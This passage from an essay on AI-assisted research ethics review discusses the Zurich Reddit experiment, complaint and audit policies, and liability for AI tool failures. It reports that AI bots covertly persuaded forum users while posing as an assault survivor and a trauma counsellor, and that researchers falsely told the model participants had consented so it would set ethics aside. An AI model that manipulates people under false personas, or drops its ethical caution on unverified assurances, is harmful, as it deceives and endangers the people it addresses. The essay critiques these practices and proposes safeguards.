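An experiment at the University of Zurich shows why this power to stop a study matters. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, without telling the users or moderators. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots made more than a thousand comments, and some posed as a sexual assault survivor or a trauma counsellor.

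Accounts of the committee's role differ. The researchers described the study as approved, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university was standing by its approval. In April 2024 the researchers had asked the ethics committee of the university's arts and social sciences faculty to review the project, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university later told 404 Media (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*) that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

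But the committee's assessments were only recommendations. A university representative told Ho (2025) that the researchers themselves were responsible for carrying out the project. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to ‘stricter review process’*, they did not follow the committee's advice. The committee had identified two of the main faults, the lack of information for participants and the conflict with the forum's rules, but this did not make the people on the forum any safer.

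The committee may have missed other problems. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva who was not on the committee, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that she would have required the moderators' permission and a later explanation to participants, with a chance to withdraw their data. She thought the trauma therapist persona would probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk, but said she might not have foreseen that persona. A good AI reviewer might have asked which identities the bots could adopt, but under Zurich's arrangement the researchers could have ignored any recommendation that resulted.

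The experiment also shows how easily people can give an AI system false assurances. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers told the model in its instructions that participants had given informed consent and that it needn't worry about ethics. An applicant could make the same false claim to a committee's tool, so the reviewer should ask for evidence of consent.

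Under the Common Rule, a board could have made all three recommendations conditions of approval. A study that the rule covers and doesn't exempt can't lawfully begin without approval, though a privately funded experiment might fall outside the rule. After the controversy, the Zurich committee said it intended to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments. Those changes may improve its advice, but participants will depend on researchers' goodwill unless the university makes that advice binding.

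### Complaints and audits after approval

The Reddit users couldn't complain during the experiment because they didn't know they were in one. Participants in an ordinary US study at least get a consent form, which must tell them whom to contact about their rights or an injury. But no federal rule lets them appeal the board's approval of a study, or gives them a right to the board's reasons like the one investigators have when a study is disapproved.

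The written rules also limit a board's own power to reopen a study. Under the Common Rule, a board can suspend or end its approval if researchers don't follow the board's requirements, or if the study is associated with unexpected serious harm. Suppose a participant in the sleeping-drug trial complains that patients feel unable to refuse the clinic's director. If the board approved that arrangement and nobody has suffered serious harm, the complaint doesn't clearly fit either ground. The board could address it at the study's next review, but that may be months away.

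A committee could fill this gap with its own complaints policy. Complaints would go to someone outside the research team. A committee member who hadn't approved the study would read the complaint and the protocol before seeing any AI report, and could ask the committee to pause recruitment. The participant would receive a written answer with reasons. The policy could require a complaint to identify a risk, a false statement or an unmet criterion before recruitment stops, so that opponents of a controversial study couldn't halt it at will.

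The policy should also accept complaints from people who never enrolled. The forum's moderators told users about the Reddit study, and residents near a hospital might be the first to notice that an ambulance trial was discouraging people from calling for help. Outside authorities can also investigate, but they may act late. SWI swissinfo.ch reported that the data protection official Blonski was concerned about the apparent profiling of Reddit users but first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individual researchers, and by then the experiment was over.

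Audits can find problems that nobody complains about. US boards already have the authority to observe the consent process or send someone else to do so. They must also have written procedures for deciding which studies need someone other than the investigator to confirm that nothing important has changed. In the sleeping-drug trial, an observer could hear how the director's staff invite patients to join, which no document would show.

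Outside auditors should also reread a random sample of approved studies without the AI report, including some for which the tool raised no warnings. By the same sample-size formula, if they reread 60 approvals and find no serious flaws, the rate of serious flaws among all approvals could still be about 5%, and higher if the auditors miss some. Publishing the results would give other hospitals some basis for comparing committees. Hosseini and colleagues point out that protocols and reviews are usually private, so other researchers can't catch a committee's mistakes as they might catch errors in a published paper.

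### Who answers for a failure

Brian Earp, who also co-wrote *Chat-IRB*, asked Kusterbeck who is responsible if the AI misses something important. The Common Rule requires both boards and institutions to comply with it. An institution doing federally funded research must also give a written assurance, signed by someone authorised to accept the rule's obligations on its behalf. The rule assigns no duties to software vendors. The division of responsibility below is an inference from what each party controls.

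| Failure | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| Members approved the trial without weighing the risk of dependence | The committee |
| The hospital never tested the tool, or gave members ten minutes per study | The institution |
| The company changed the model without notice, or overstated its accuracy | The vendor |
| The application falsely claimed that every earlier trial had succeeded | The investigator |

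Several parties may share responsibility for a single failure. If an unannounced update makes the tool miss the warning about dependence, the vendor should answer for the update, but the members still approved a form they had a duty to read. The hospital should answer too if its contract allowed silent updates. Blaming the vendor doesn't excuse the others, because their shares of the blame needn't add up to a fixed total.

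Who pays an injured participant depends on local law and contracts. A software vendor may limit how much it owes the hospital, which would leave the hospital to pay more of any damages. The hospital can't use the consent form to pass that risk on to participants. The Common Rule prohibits wording that makes them give up legal rights, or that releases the investigator, sponsor, institution or its agents from liability for negligence. It's less certain whether the vendor would count as an agent.

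Before signing the contract, the hospital should negotiate for advance notice of updates, the right to run and publish its own tests, access to the records, and prompt reports of errors that other customers find. Vendors may resist publication, but the hospital needs to be able to disclose the tool's failures to explain honestly to participants how it protects them.

Some commercial boards use AI tools in their reviews, and a board that built its own tool would be both the ethics committee and the software vendor. A hospital that relies on such a board would have no separate contract for the software. But for federally funded, non-exempt research, the Common Rule requires the hospital and the board to document how they divide their responsibilities. The hospital could use that document to require test results, notice of updates and access to the AI's part of the file.
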